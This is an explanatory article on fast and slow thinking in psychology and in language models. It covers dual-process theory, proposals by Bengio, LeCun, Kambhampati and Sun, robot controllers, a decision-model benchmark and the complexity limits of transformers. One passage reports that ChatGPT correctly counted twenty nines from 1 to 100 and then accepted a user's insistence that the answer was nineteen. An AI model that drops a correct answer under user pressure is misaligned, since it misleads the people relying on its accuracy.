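# Fast and slow thinking in language models, and whether agency needs a body

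## Fast and slow thinking, and how a language model produces text

Dual-process theories in psychology hold that human thinking comes in two kinds, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. Many writers call these System 1 and System 2. AI researchers use the distinction to describe language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and what these models lack. A second debate is about whether a program that handles only text can understand what it produces or have goals of its own, or whether understanding and goals require a body of some kind.

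### The two kinds of thinking

The usual illustration is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents. But if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.00, which is only 90 cents more. If the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1.00 and the two together cost 2b + 1.00 = 1.10, so b = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

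The arithmetic is easy, but many capable people get it wrong. Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, the revised text of his Nobel lecture, reports that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan gave the wrong answer. He thinks $1.10 separates so naturally into a dollar and ten cents that the wrong answer comes to mind before people check it, and that many never do.

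Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gathered evidence that the wrong answer comes to mind first. People who solved the puzzle had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, but nobody had crossed out 5 cents and answered 10. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of people would get the puzzle right, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because they had noticed how tempting the wrong answer was. People also do better on a version with the same structure but less convenient numbers, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. No answer comes to mind immediately, so people calculate (the bagel costs 12 cents). Frederick combined the bat and ball puzzle with two similar ones into a short test, the Cognitive Reflection Test, and gave it to 3,428 people, mostly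 university students. A third solved none of the puzzles and 17 percent solved all three.

Fast thinking can be good thinking. Kahneman gives the examples of a chess master who walks past a game and sees a mate in three, and an experienced nurse who notices the first signs of heart failure. After years of practice, both do this quickly and without effort.

### Where the theory came from, and what defines the two kinds

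The modern theory grew out of another puzzle, the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. Only an A without a 3 can break the rule, so the right choice is A and 7. About one person in ten chooses correctly. Most choose A alone or A and 3, the cards the rule mentions, and then justify their choice by appealing to the logic of the task. In 1975 Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed that one process produces the choice and another produces the justification.

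In 1996, Steven Sloman distinguished an associative system, which works by similarity, from a rule-based one. He argued that the two run side by side and can leave a person with contradictory beliefs. Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the neutral labels System 1 and System 2, and Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized them. In Kahneman's version, the two systems don't start together. The fast process first produces a default answer, and the slow one may or may not step in afterwards. Gronchi and Perini (2024), in *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models*, describe later versions in which this order is less clear. In one, the fast process can also produce simple logical answers.

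Many authors contributed to a long list of contrasts between the two kinds of thinking: fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, biased and correct, old and recent in evolution. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) hold that only a few features define the two kinds and that the others just tend to accompany them.

| | Fast, intuitive processing | Slow, deliberate processing | Status |
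|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Not required | Required | Defining |
| Mode of operation | Autonomous | Cognitive decoupling, mental simulation | Defining |
| Speed | Fast | Slow | Correlate |
| Order | Parallel | Serial | Correlate |
| Basis | Associative | Rule-based | Correlate |
| Awareness | Nonconscious | Conscious | Correlate |
| Typical answer | Biased | Normatively correct | Correlate |

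Working memory is the store in which a person briefly keeps and manipulates a few items. Cognitive decoupling means keeping a supposition separate from one's beliefs, so that one can reason about a case that may not be real. Testing the first answer to the bat-and-ball problem uses both. A person supposes that the ball costs 10 cents, holds that price in mind, works out the price of the bat, and compares the difference between the two prices with the dollar in the question. An autonomous process needs neither and runs whenever its trigger appears, as when a familiar face brings a name to mind.

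Kahneman considers effort the most useful sign of which system is at work, because people have a limited capacity for effort and two demanding tasks disrupt each other. He predicts that more people would fail the bat-and-ball problem while trying to remember a list of words. Evans and Stanovich leave effort off their list and treat it as something that varies within deliberate thinking, which can be careful or casual. They also reject the common inferences that a quick answer must have come from an intuitive process and that deliberate thinking must arrive at the right answer.

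Their case for working memory rests largely on experiments that interfere with it. In a 1983 study, Evans and two colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed from premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion does not follow, but it is believable, and 71 percent accepted it. Only 10 percent accepted an argument of the same form with the unbelievable conclusion that some millionaires are not rich. Later experimenters hurried participants or gave them something to memorise at the same time. Logical accuracy fell, and the influence of belief rose. If the interference had only made the task harder, people should have guessed more, and belief should have lost influence too. The results fit an account in which interference weakens a deliberate process but not an intuitive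 one, though some psychologists still prefer an account with a single process.

Evans and Stanovich have replaced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing. They argue that "System 1" suggests a single mechanism, although the term covers many unrelated ones, from emotional reactions to overlearned habits. AI researchers have mostly kept the older labels.

### How a language model writes

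A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network to predict the next token across an enormous collection of writing. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark.

To produce text, software first cuts the input into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through the network's layers in order. Each layer combines information from different positions in the text and transforms the result. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. This run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and starts the next pass on the longer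 text.

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, writes the procedure as a product. If x is the input and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of one token given the input and all the tokens before it. If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.6, and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the whole answer has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Writing takes time because each forward pass needs the token produced by the previous one, so an answer of n tokens needs n passes in sequence. Engineers reduce the work by storing intermediate results from earlier tokens, but the passes still have to run one after another.

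While the model writes, its weights stay the same but the text changes from one pass to the next, so the text can hold intermediate results as well as communicate. If the input is the bat-and-ball puzzle followed by the words "The ball costs", the model has to work out how probable "5" and "10" are in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. If it first writes out the equation and simplifies it to 2b = 0.10, that line is part of the input when it produces the answer, and it only has to halve 0.10. Such intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Users first obtained it by asking for steps or by including worked examples in the input. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, produce it without being asked because their developers trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning.

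A single-pass decision model writes no text. It takes an input and a fixed set of options, such as "spam" and "not spam", and returns a probability for each option after one forward pass. Roitman calls these "System 1 decision models" and says they typically respond in 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a model that writes out its answer. Roitman notes that the gap depends on hardware and model size.

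Everything in a chain of thought comes from the model and its input. In a language agent, the model's output changes something outside the text, and the consequences come back as new input. The agent consists of a language model inside an ordinary program that runs in a loop and gives the model access to tools. If a user asks why a website is down, the model may write a command that opens the server's log. The program recognises the command, runs it and adds the resulting lines of the log to the text. The next forward pass takes those lines into account, and the model may then write a command that restarts the server. The program can also save notes in a file and insert them into later inputs, which serves as a memory. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the program reaches a limit.

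Researchers disagree about which kind of human thinking resembles the way a language model produces text. Gronchi and Perini assume that neural networks correspond to System 1, because they pick up statistical regularities, and that programs working with explicit rules and symbols correspond to System 2. Roitman calls large language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce text slowly, one token after another, but insists that this is an analogy and not a claim about mechanism. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) treat the two systems as ends of a scale, training the same models to give intuitive answers, stepwise answers, or mixtures of the two.

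The disagreement arises partly because different features are used to distinguish fast from slow thinking. Roitman classifies machines by the number of passes, and Gronchi and Perini by whether they work with associations or rules. Evans and Stanovich treat both speed and the use of rules as correlates rather than defining features. Applying their definition to a machine would mean asking whether it has something that functions as working memory and whether it can keep a supposition separate from what it treats as true.

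### Understanding, bodies and goals

In the second debate, *grounding* means the connection that makes an internal symbol or state be about something in the world. Someone who reads the bat-and-ball puzzle has probably held a ball, but if a model learned only from text, its training data contained only the word "ball" among other words. One point in dispute is whether the patterns among words can supply the connection.

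*Embodiment* is having a body through which a system senses and acts. Authors use the term in a weak sense, which includes a robot with a camera and a gripper, and in a strong sense, which requires a body that keeps itself alive. *Homeostasis* is the process by which a system keeps internal variables within the range it needs to keep existing. For example, the human body holds its temperature near 37 °C by sweating and shivering, and people die if it strays far enough.

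*Agency* is the capacity to act towards goals. Some authors also require that the goals be the system's own, meaning that the system's own condition determines what counts as success. An animal looking for water meets that requirement, but a chess program does not, because its designers decided what counts as winning. A language agent repairing a website seems to be in the same position as the chess program. Authors who require only that behaviour reliably bring about some outcome can call all three agents.

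Both debates are about what must be added to a text predictor before it thinks or acts for itself. For thinking, the proposals range from a separate reasoning system to only more forward passes. For action, some authors require sensory contact with the world, others a body with needs, and others reward that the system gains from its own experience. Some hold that a language model in a loop with tools is already enough.

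## The view that a language model is a fast system and needs a separate slow one

Several AI researchers think that a network trained to predict text does only the fast kind of thinking, and that engineers will have to build the slow kind separately. They disagree about what to build. Yoshua Bengio wants neural networks with a different internal organisation. Yann LeCun wants a network that predicts the results of actions, so that a machine can compare plans before it acts. For the slow part, Subbarao Kambhampati would use ordinary software that checks a language model's output, and Ron Sun would use a system of explicit rules.

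### Thinking about a few things at a time

Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, set out his version of this view in a 2019 lecture called *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*. He argued that networks had become good at things people do quickly and cannot explain, such as recognising a face, but failed when conditions differed from their training data. People cope better with change. A French driver who rents a car in London has to concentrate on keeping left, but she can still use nearly everything else she knows about driving.

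Bengio's explanation of this ability goes back to his 2017 paper *The Consciousness Prior*. At any moment the mind holds a great deal of information, but attention selects only a few elements, and those few make up a conscious thought. The thought that a ball will fall if someone lets go of it involves a handful of variables and is almost always right. Bengio proposes that much high-level knowledge has this form. In mathematical terms, the joint probability of all the high-level variables is then proportional to a product of factors,

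P(s) ∝ f₁(s₁) × f₂(s₂) × … × fₘ(sₘ),

where each group sⱼ contains only a few of the variables. When something in the world changes, only one or two factors have to change with it. For the French driver, the factor that connects the country with the side of the road changes, while the factors for braking and steering stay as they were.

Anirudh Goyal and Bengio developed the idea in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2022). An inductive bias is an assumption that leads a learning system to favor some solutions over others before it sees any data. Goyal and Bengio recommend building networks from modules that hold separate pieces of knowledge and exchange little information, and using variables that stand for causes. Gronchi and Perini cite Bengio's lecture when they equate System 2 with symbolic processing, but Bengio wanted the slow process to be a trained neural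 network too.

The emphasis on causes returns in a position paper by the computer scientist Thomas Trappenberg. Trappenberg, in *Foundation models are not the brain*, proposes a large network such as a language model for System 1 and a causal model for System 2. He illustrates the difference with cancer (C), smoking (S) and anxiety (A), whose joint probability he writes as

P(C, S, A) = P(C | S, A) × P(S | A) × P(A).

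Anyone with enough medical records can estimate the three factors and predict who is likely to develop cancer. But they can't tell from the records alone whether smoking causes cancer or whether, in a deliberately far-fetched alternative, anxiety causes cancer and also leads people to smoke. Giving up smoking helps only in the first case. A system that has to choose an action therefore needs a representation of what would happen if someone intervened, which Trappenberg thinks language models mostly lack.

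Trappenberg's two systems can give different answers, so he adds an arbitrator that decides which of them controls behaviour. He cites an earlier model of arm movement with the same design, in which the fast system handled practised movements and gradual changes, such as the arm growing, and the slow system took over after sudden changes, such as putting on prism glasses. He concedes that nobody yet knows how a machine should learn its causal model. He also thinks that reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 most likely recall memorised patterns of reasoning, but he infers this from how engineers build them, which is weak evidence about what they can do.

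### LeCun's planning machine

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed the most detailed design in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He objects that a language model produces one token after another and never compares complete courses of action, so it cannot search for the best way to reach a goal. His proposed machine can act in two modes, which he likens to Kahneman's two systems.

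In Mode 1, a perception module turns sensor readings into an internal description of the situation, and a policy network turns that description directly into an action, without making any predictions or comparisons.

Mode 2 adds a world model, a network that takes a description of a situation and a possible action and predicts the resulting situation. The procedure has five steps.

1. The perception module describes the current situation, s₀.
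2. A module called the actor proposes a sequence of actions, a₀, a₁, and so on.
3. The world model predicts the situations these actions would lead to, s₁, s₂, up to s_T.
4. A cost module assigns a number to each predicted situation and adds them up: F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T).
5. The actor changes the actions to lower F, and the machine repeats steps 3 to 5 until it finds no better sequence.

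The machine then carries out the first action, looks at the result and plans again. Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from behind a vase. For reaching straight across, it predicts three situations with costs 0, 10 and 0, because its arm would knock over the vase in the second. For going around the vase, the predicted costs are 1, 1 and 1. The totals are 10 and 3, so the robot goes around, without first having to try the direct route.

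Mode 2 is slow, so LeCun wants the machine to use its plans as training examples for the policy network. After enough training, the network produces the same actions in one step, much as a nurse learns with experience to recognize heart failure at a glance.

The cost module has a fixed part and a trainable part. The fixed part, the intrinsic cost, measures how uncomfortable a situation is for the machine, and LeCun compares it to pain and hunger. A designer might make it high when the battery runs low or a joint is under strain, and low when nearby people seem happy. The trainable part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun keeps the intrinsic cost fixed so that the machine cannot learn to accept bad outcomes. These drives come from an engineer, unlike the needs of an animal that dies if it does not eat.

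LeCun and his colleagues have since built parts of this design. They began with networks that learn by predicting hidden parts of images and videos. The networks predict an abstract description of each hidden part and ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The team then trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot recordings and used it to control robot arms in laboratories that did not appear in the recordings.

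The arms plan much as Mode 2 prescribes. A user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the cost is the distance between the network's description of that picture and its description of the predicted outcome. The planner tries many action sequences, keeps the best, tries variations on them, and executes the first action. Planning one action takes about 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a planner whose model generates full video. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 percent at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. These results are evidence that planning with a learned world model works for short manipulation tasks. They don't test the intrinsic cost, because the user's picture sets the robot's goal. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to continue working on world models.

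### Checkers and explicit rules

Kambhampati, who works on automated planning, argues that a language model cannot be working out the answers to hard questions, because it does about the same amount of computation for each token however hard the question is. He concludes that it must be retrieving something plausible. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues treat the model as a good source of guesses and use other programs to decide whether to accept them.

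A standard test is Blocksworld, in which a planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. The language model writes a plan, and a verifier, an ordinary program containing the rules, checks it move by move. If the plan picks up a block that has another on top of it, the verifier reports the faulty move, a controller adds the report to the model's input, and the model tries again. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a plan or the controller runs out of attempts. Any accepted plan obeys the rules, however poor the model is, provided the verifier's rules are correct.

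With a verifier and up to 15 attempts, GPT-4 solved 82 percent of the Blocksworld problems, against roughly a third alone. When the researchers disguised the same problems by renaming the objects and actions, it reached only about 10 percent with the verifier, which can reject wrong plans but relies on GPT-4 to produce a correct one. Newer models have weakened the argument from fixed computation per token, because a long chain of thought gives a model many more passes. Kambhampati's own group reported later in 2024 that o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones with no verifier. Its answers still aren't guaranteed to be correct, though, and for a task such as scheduling aircraft a guarantee may matter more than the average score.

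Whether the language model can override the verifier also matters. Gronchi and Perini give an example from November 2023, when they asked ChatGPT how often the digit 9 appears from 1 to 100. It correctly answered 20, but when they insisted that the answer was 19, it agreed. They take this as a sign that language models need symbolic partners, but the ChatGPT they used already had a plug-in for symbolic mathematics, which the language model could override. In Kambhampati's loop, persuading the language model doesn't change what the verifier accepts.

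Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic programs, and designs differ in how the two parts interact. Gronchi and Perini match these designs to rival psychological theories. In a serial design, one part works on the other's output, as in Kahneman's account. In a parallel design, both parts produce an answer and a formula combines the two. Gronchi and Perini found no AI counterpart to a theory by the psychologists Wim De Neys and Tamara Glumicic, in which a low-effort monitor runs all the time and triggers effortful reasoning only when it detects a conflict.

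One of the best results for this approach came from AlphaGeometry, a serial design that Google DeepMind published in 2024. It pairs a symbolic program that derives every consequence of a geometry problem with a language model that suggests new points and lines when the program gets stuck. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the symbolic program alone solved 14. Geometry suits this arrangement because a program can check every step, which isn't possible for most everyday questions.

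Sun's proposal is broader, since he wants to model a whole mind. In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (2024), he argues that language models correspond to human intuition and instinct. Both work by association and similarity, pick up statistical patterns from a great deal of experience, and follow rules only loosely. He distinguishes the two kinds of thinking by how a system represents what it knows, rather than by speed. One kind uses explicit symbols that the system can apply precisely, while the other uses knowledge spread across a network that gives approximate results.

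Sun builds on Clarion, a computer model of the mind he has developed over decades. Clarion has separate subsystems for action, for reasoning and memory, for motivation, and for monitoring the others. Each subsystem has two levels. At the upper level, nodes stand for concepts and rules connect them. At the lower level, a neural network represents each concept by many small features. The new version, Clarion_L, uses language models at the lower level of two subsystems, one to supply intuition for reasoning and another to supply instinct for action.

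When the lower level acquires a skill, Clarion can extract a rule from it and store the rule in the upper level. When the upper level applies a rule repeatedly, the lower level gradually learns it as a habit. In earlier experiments with small neural networks, Sun and his colleagues found that the two levels together learned faster and transferred their skills better than either alone. Sun describes Clarion_L as a design and reports no tests of it.

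Sun admits that larger language models might one day do everything the upper level does. He recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted computers would never beat the best chess players because they lacked intuition, and that Deep Blue then won by brute computation. Sun would still keep the levels separate, because people can inspect explicit rules, trace a decision back to them and change one without retraining a network. These are good reasons for engineers to prefer two parts, but they are not evidence that one network could not reason as well. His evidence that language models fail to follow rules strictly also comes largely from tests between 2021 and 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

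### Two networks compared with one

If separation itself improves reasoning, two networks should outperform a single network with the same resources. Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, using a design by Luyang Liu and colleagues at Google. A base model processes the input, and a second network, the coprocessor, uses the base model's intermediate results to produce a short series of vectors called latents. The base model takes in the latents and then generates its answer. Like a chain of thought, the coprocessor adds computation between question and answer, but it uses vectors instead of words.

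Liu's team trained only the coprocessor and left the base model's weights fixed. Coda-Forno and colleagues suspected that the two networks communicated poorly and tried two remedies. One fed the coprocessor's results into every layer of the base model, rather than only at the bottom as in the original design. The other kept the original connection and trained both networks together. Their control was a single network with about half as many weights as the pair, given the same number of extra input vectors and trained on the same amount of text.

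They used two small models, GPT-2 with 124 million weights and Qwen-3 with 600 million. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the average score on five tests of general knowledge and common sense.

| Design | GSM8K, GPT-2 | GSM8K, Qwen-3 | General tests, GPT-2 | General tests, Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks, Liu's original design | 16.5 | 22.4 | 44.8 | 42.8 |
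| Two networks, connected at every layer | 12.0 | 24.0 | 46.3 | 47.2 |
| Two networks, trained together | 31.5 | 38.6 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| One network with extra vectors | 26.5 | 38.5 | 48.1 | 40.7 |

Training the networks together worked best, but on Qwen-3 the single network came within 0.1 points of the pair in mathematics, while on GPT-2 it trailed by 5 points. The pair's largest lead, 8.7 points, was on Qwen-3's general tests. That lead is hard to interpret because further training on ordinary web text lowered Qwen-3's scores, and the pair's scores may have fallen less. The researchers also trained a larger GPT-2 with as many weights as the two networks combined, and it predicted text better than the pair. They note that the comparison was somewhat unfair because the pair's coprocessor had to be trained from scratch.

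The second network added so little because its latents were nearly redundant. If each latent carried out a different step, the latents should vary in different directions. But after general training, the directions that accounted for one latent's variation also captured about 99 percent of another's, so the coprocessor was computing nearly the same thing for each one. Adding more latents also rarely helped with reasoning.

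Coda-Forno and colleagues then penalised this duplication during training. They tested the result on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A player can make 65 from 19, 36, 55 and 7, for example, with 55 + 36 − 7 − 19. With 16 latents, accuracy rose from 51.1 to 62.6 percent. The penalty brought no consistent gain on GSM8K and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A division of labour can therefore help on some problems, but connecting two networks is not enough to produce one. No one knows whether this holds for models a thousand times larger.

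### Why robots use two networks

Engineers who build robots have a more practical reason to separate the two systems. A robot that picks up a glass has to correct its grip many times a second, and a network large enough to interpret "put the groceries away" runs too slowly to do that. At eight decisions a second, a hand moving at one metre per second travels 12.5 centimetres between decisions, compared with half a centimetre at 200 decisions a second.

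The robotics company Figure announced a two-network robot controller called Helix in February 2025. The larger network is a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. It has 7 billion weights, runs 7 to 9 times a second, and sends a vector summarising the scene and the instruction to a motor network with 80 million weights. The motor network uses the latest summary and new camera images to adjust the robot's arms, hands and upper body 200 times a second. Figure calls the large network System 2 and the small one System 1.

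NVIDIA's GR00T N1, released a month later, has the same structure. Of its 2.2 billion weights, 1.34 billion belong to the vision-language model, which runs at 10 cycles a second. The motor part produces 120 steps of movement a second, generating them 16 at a time. Both companies trained their two networks together, so that errors in the movements also changed the weights of the slow network. Figure also built a time lag into the training so that the motor network would learn to work with a slightly outdated summary.

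In these robots the language model is part of the slow half, which interprets, while the smaller, fast network controls movement. Neither half searches through possible plans as LeCun's Mode 2 does. The number of networks depends on how fast different parts of the job have to run, not on psychological theory. In January 2026 Figure added a third, System 0, which runs 1,000 times a second to keep the robot balanced. Neither company compared its robot with a single network that was equally large and fast, so the robots show that separate networks can solve the problem of delay, but not whether separation improves decisions.

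### Fast models for decisions

Single-pass decision models, which return probabilities for fixed options without writing text, involve the same trade-off in software. Roitman estimates that a text-writing model can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision. In October 2026, *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 10 single-pass decision models and 20 ordinary language models on the same decisions, which made it clearer what users give up in exchange.

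Most of the questions require a judgement about a given text, such as whether a message is an attempt at fraud or whether a patch fixes a bug. There are 78,362 such questions in 87 tasks. A further test puts the models in 127 simulated environments, including web shops, customer service, games and driving, where each choice changes the model's next input. In these closed loops, the score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

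Chen and colleagues also graded the model's probabilities using the Brier score, where lower is better. For each question, they took the difference between the probability the model gave each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, then squared these differences and added them up. With two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.7 scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A model that gives the wrong one 0.7 scores 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98, and a model that is certain and wrong scores 2.

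| Model | How it answered | Accuracy, single judgements (%) | Brier score | Typical delay (ms) | Success in closed loops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reasoned first, at its lowest setting | 81.1 | 0.232 | 2,293 | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Sol | Wrote probabilities without reasoning | 77.4 | 0.340 | 1,446 | Not tested |
| Gemma-4-31B | One forward pass | 73.9 | 0.474 | 60 | 32.9 |
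| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | One forward pass, decision model | 73.0 | 0.343 | 228 | 26.5 |
| Jev | One forward pass, decision model | 72.6 | 0.349 | 321 | 17.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Wrote probabilities without reasoning | 71.2 | 0.461 | 1,276 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | One forward pass | 70.2 | 0.391 | 105 | 26.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Reasoned first, at its lowest setting | 68.7 | 0.589 | 183 | 24.7 |

The best decision model, Vega, trails Claude Opus 5.5 by about 8 points. A thousand requests to Opus cost $10.38, compared with 5 cents for Jev, which is nearly as accurate as Vega. Paying more for Opus adds almost no accuracy on some kinds of question, such as processing batches of items, where Opus and Vega are within a point of each other. The gap is larger at forecasting, where Opus reaches 61.6 percent and the best decision model reaches 48.3 percent.

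The gap does not measure the effect of slow thinking alone, because Opus is also a different and presumably much larger model. GPT-6 Sol scored 77.4 percent without reasoning, practically the same as Grok 4.7 with reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B allows a fairer comparison, because Vega is the same model with further training. Qwen gets 70.2 percent right when it answers in one pass and 75.6 percent when it can write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, so slow thinking adds 5.4 points here. The extra training raises the one-pass score to 73.0 percent.

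Reasoning also made Qwen overconfident. Its average confidence in its chosen answer rose from 81 to 97 percent, far more than its accuracy, and its Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430, compared with 0.343 for Vega. Short reasoning could also do harm: when Chen and colleagues cut the reasoning off after 128 tokens, one model, DiffusionGemma, fell from 69.7 to 56.3 percent. They had not told the models about the limit, so the fall may be due more to the interruption than to the brevity of the reasoning.

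In the closed-loop tests, Gemma-4-31B, an ordinary language model, had the highest success rate at 32.9 percent, while four small decision models reached at most 3.1 percent. Gemma's lead did not come from deliberation. Chen and colleagues switched its reasoning off and read the probabilities of the answer labels after a single forward pass, so it produced no more text than the decision models did. Size explains the results better than the kind of model does. The four small decision models have between 0.4 and 8 billion weights, and ordinary language models with fewer than 10 billion did little better, at under 6 percent. Vega, with 27 billion, matched the model it came from. Size is not a complete explanation, though, since Qwen3-32B succeeded only 6.6 percent of the time.

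Gpt-oss-20b was the only model in the closed loops that reasoned before choosing, and it scored 24.7 percent, behind Gemma, Vega and Qwen3.8-27B. It reasoned as little as its settings allow, and Chen and colleagues did not run it with reasoning off, so the results don't show how much the reasoning helped. The models also didn't have to come up with their own actions. The software around the model lists the choices, and in some coding tasks another language model writes them, so a decision model that does well here still depends on something else for its options.

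Accuracy on single decisions did not guarantee success over many. Vega, Jev and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B each chose correctly in 67.8 percent of recorded situations, but in closed loops they succeeded 26.5, 17.4 and 5.7 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that mistakes accumulate because a wrong move changes every later situation. Models with the same error rate may also differ in how serious their mistakes are and how well they recover, which a test on recorded situations cannot measure.

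In some of the games and driving tasks, the environment keeps changing while a model decides. If a driving simulation advances every 50 milliseconds and the model takes 300 milliseconds to choose an action, the car repeats its previous action for six steps, and the new action is based on a situation that has passed. An accurate answer can therefore be worse than a rough one that comes in time. Figure and NVIDIA solved this problem with a separate motor network.

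Where a second or two of delay does no harm, a company can combine fast and slow models in a cascade. The fast model answers every request, and software sends the ones it answers with low probability to the slow model. If the software kept Jev's answers to 80 percent of requests and sent the rest to Opus, a thousand requests would cost about $2.13, roughly a fifth of the price of sending them all to Opus. This works only if the fast model tends to give lower probabilities to its wrong answers, so the quality of its probabilities matters as much as its accuracy. Gemma is slightly more accurate than Vega but would make a poor first stage, because it gives its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.999 on 87 percent of questions.

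The case for separate parts is therefore strong when time or money is short, or when a program outside the language model can check the result. None of these experiments shows that a separate slow network reasons better than a single network with as many weights and as much computation. In the closest comparison, the single network did about as well at mathematics, and Qwen's 5.4 points came from letting the same network run for longer.

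## The view that the same network deliberates when it runs for longer

Qwen's gain from reasoning fits the view that a fast network can reason slowly, without a second network, by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compares this process to a person doing mathematics in a notebook. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes a chain of thought as a loop through the same layers that adds one token each time.

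Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computational resources they require, gives a precise form to Kambhampati's objection about fixed computation per token. It shows that one pass through the network does have limits, and how far written steps extend them.

### What one pass can compute

Suppose a text lists a hundred flips of a light switch and asks whether the light is on at the end. A reader can count the flips and check whether the number is odd, without following the switch through the list. Now suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and the text lists swaps and asks for the final order: exchange the cups in places 1 and 3, then those in places 3 and 5, and so on. Counting doesn't help here, because the order of the swaps matters. These two swaps turn A B C D E into C B E D A, but in reverse order they give E B A D C.

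*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses an example like this to explain what a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, cannot do in one pass. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions of the text at once, so a longer text adds parallel work but no more sequential steps. Every problem a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰, which contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the number of components grows no faster than some power of the input length. Such circuits can count, so they can easily solve the light switch problem.

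Following five cups is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If the classes do differ, no transformer of fixed depth can follow the cups through lists of every length, whatever its weights. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that one can convert any other state-tracking problem in NC¹ into a problem about rearranging five objects, so the cups stand for many other tasks. Merrill and his co-authors give the examples of tracking the variables in a program and tracking who holds what in a story.

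The words "every length" matter because a single pass doesn't have to go through the swaps one by one. It can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes three rounds for eight swaps and ten for 1,024. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate that for a family of problems that includes the cups, 32 layers are enough for sequences of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for up to 440,000. Each doubling of the length therefore takes about four more layers. So the limit on one pass may not matter at ordinary lengths, provided training finds weights that use the layers this well.

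### What written steps add

To follow the cups in writing, a model records the arrangement after every swap.

| Swap | Arrangement written down |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Places 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Places 4 and 2 | C D E B A |

Five cups have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible arrangements, so 120 symbols are enough to name them all. In each pass, the network finds the next swap in the input, looks up how that swap changes the last arrangement, and writes the symbol for the new one. Each symbol depends only on the one before it and the next swap, so every pass does a small job of constant size, even if the list has thousands of swaps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves a general result in the same way.

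How much the network gains depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, such as the light switch |
| About log n | Little more, and still not the cups |
| About n | Every problem that requires tracking a fixed set of states, including the cups |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a power of n |

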